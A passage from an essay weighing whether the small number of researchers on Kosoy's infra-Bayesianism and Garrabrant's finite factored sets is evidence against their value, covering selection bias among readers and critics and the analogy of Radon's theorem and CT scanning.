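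These figures are rough. The leader of another agent foundations group commented on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* that its estimate of "1–10" researchers should have been 2. The ranges in the table are too wide to show whether one person or several work on factored space models, but they do support the broad comparison that sparse coding alone has roughly 17 to 33 times as many people as Kosoy's whole agenda.

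Competition from other methods is probably a larger obstacle for finite factored sets, since researchers already use autoencoders and causal abstraction on neural networks. Even among theories of concepts, factored space models are listed in the same entry as other candidates, such as natural latents and condensation. A researcher could pass over Garrabrant's theory because an alternative was more readily available, without thinking the theory wrong.

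Popularity does not prove value either. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists critiques of sparse coding, including one that reports negative results on practical tasks and a decision to give the method lower priority, and another that argues it finds interpretations even in networks with random weights. These weaknesses came to light within a few years because so many people were trying the method. A theory with three people working on it is not tested in this way, so its value stays uncertain, which does not mean that it is low.

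### Who reads, and who reports back

The people who study these theories are a selected group. MATS is the later name of the programme where Matolcsi wrote his review. Its *Agent Foundations*, a page for applicants who want Kosoy as a mentor, requires experience of proving difficult original theorems, a background in fields such as topology and functional analysis, and solutions to a set of mathematical problems. These requirements are sensible for the work, but they also mean that nearly everyone who gets that far already likes mathematics and is good at it, and may enjoy the theory for reasons unrelated to AI.

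A second round of selection follows, because people who think well of the theory tend to stay and write papers that extend it. Those who don't mostly leave without saying why, since criticising a mentor's work takes effort and brings little reward. An outsider who counts opinions inside the group will therefore, on average, find more support than the theory deserves.

Published criticism can also be biased. Suppose that five people study a theory carefully, with the error rates assumed earlier, and that only those who reject it write about it. At least one of the five will reject a valuable theory 83 per cent of the time, and a worthless one almost always. An outsider who learns only that somebody has published a critique should therefore lower the probability that the theory is valuable from 10 per cent to about 8.5 per cent. A rejection by a single reader chosen in advance would have lowered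 it to 4.5 per cent. The contents of the critique can be much more informative than its existence, because an outsider can check the arguments.

Matolcsi was drawn to the subject as a mathematician, so his disappointment can't come from a dislike of abstraction. But *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also lists him as a critic of the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. He may simply set a high standard for theoretical programmes, in which case his rejection of any one of them is weaker evidence against it. To its credit, Kosoy's side has not hidden his verdict, and the page for applicants links to his review under the heading of criticism.

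A remedy would be to choose several capable readers before they have formed a view, pay them for their time, and publish whatever they conclude. It would cost much less than a year of research. The public record of either theory contains nothing close to this, and the 2023 bounty paid for explanations rather than judgements.

### How worried should an outsider be?

The case for treating neglect as a warning can rest on the few dozen people who share the programmes' aims, can read the mathematics, and in many cases know the researchers who developed it, rather than on the thousands who never looked. These few dozen had good reason to use a theory that removed an obstacle in their own work. Demski, the clearest example, wanted to apply infra-Bayesianism, but the research plan he published after leaving MIRI concerns when one intelligent system can trust another and doesn't mention it. MIRI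 judged that most alignment research, including to some extent its own, had made little progress relative to what was needed, and that much of the field was working on topics other than the main difficulty.

Kosoy is the most prominent person to hold the opposite view. She thinks the field needs far more theory than it has, so she sees the small number of theorists as part of the problem and not as a guide to the value of their work. Petillo, introducing his interview with her, described a trade-off that supports her case. Anyone can discuss in everyday words whether a machine has goals, but those words are too vague to settle the question. A theory precise enough to settle it will immediately lose most of that audience. Demski is also a weaker example for the other side because he had never become fluent in the theory and then spent much of a year securing his income.

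The warning seems justified against any claim that either theory is close to practical use, because colleagues in nearby areas would be the first to notice, and they have not acted as if it were true. It is much weaker against the claim that the theories are sound, or that they will matter in twenty years, because most potential users have not taken a position on those questions.

### A theorem that waited fifty years

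In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon proved that one can reconstruct a function on a plane from its totals along all the straight lines that cross it. An X-ray measurement gives one such total, the amount of radiation the body absorbs along a line, so Radon's theorem is the mathematical basis for turning these measurements into a picture of a slice through the body.

Nobody in medicine used Radon's paper for half a century. The physicist Allan Cormack ran into the same problem in the 1950s, found no solution in the literature, and published his own in 1963 and 1964. He recalled in his Nobel lecture that there had been virtually no response, and that the most interesting request for a copy came from a Swiss centre for avalanche research. He learned of Radon's paper only years after starting on the problem. Doctors made the first clinical scan in 1971, using a scanner built by the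 engineer Godfrey Hounsfield, who shared a Nobel Prize with Cormack in 1979.

Anyone who judged Radon's theorem in 1960 by its medical uses would have badly underestimated its importance. But Cormack rediscovered the result he needed, so Radon's proof, though correct and important, was unnecessary for this purpose. Kosoy and Appel's update rule was also a rediscovery. If later researchers tend to rediscover what they need, a theory can be valuable even when the early work on it makes little difference.

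Another difference is that Radon's theorem was complete, but applying it required cheap computers and a machine to take the measurements, which came later. Infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets still lack fast algorithms and large parts of the theory that would connect them to AI systems.

Even a closer match would prove little, because people remember Radon's paper because of the scanner. The calculation requires two numbers, the share of valuable theories that go unused and the share of worthless theories that go unused. Radon's example shows only that the first is above zero. To estimate either number, a historian would have to trace every theory that mathematicians published in 1917, including those nobody has read since.
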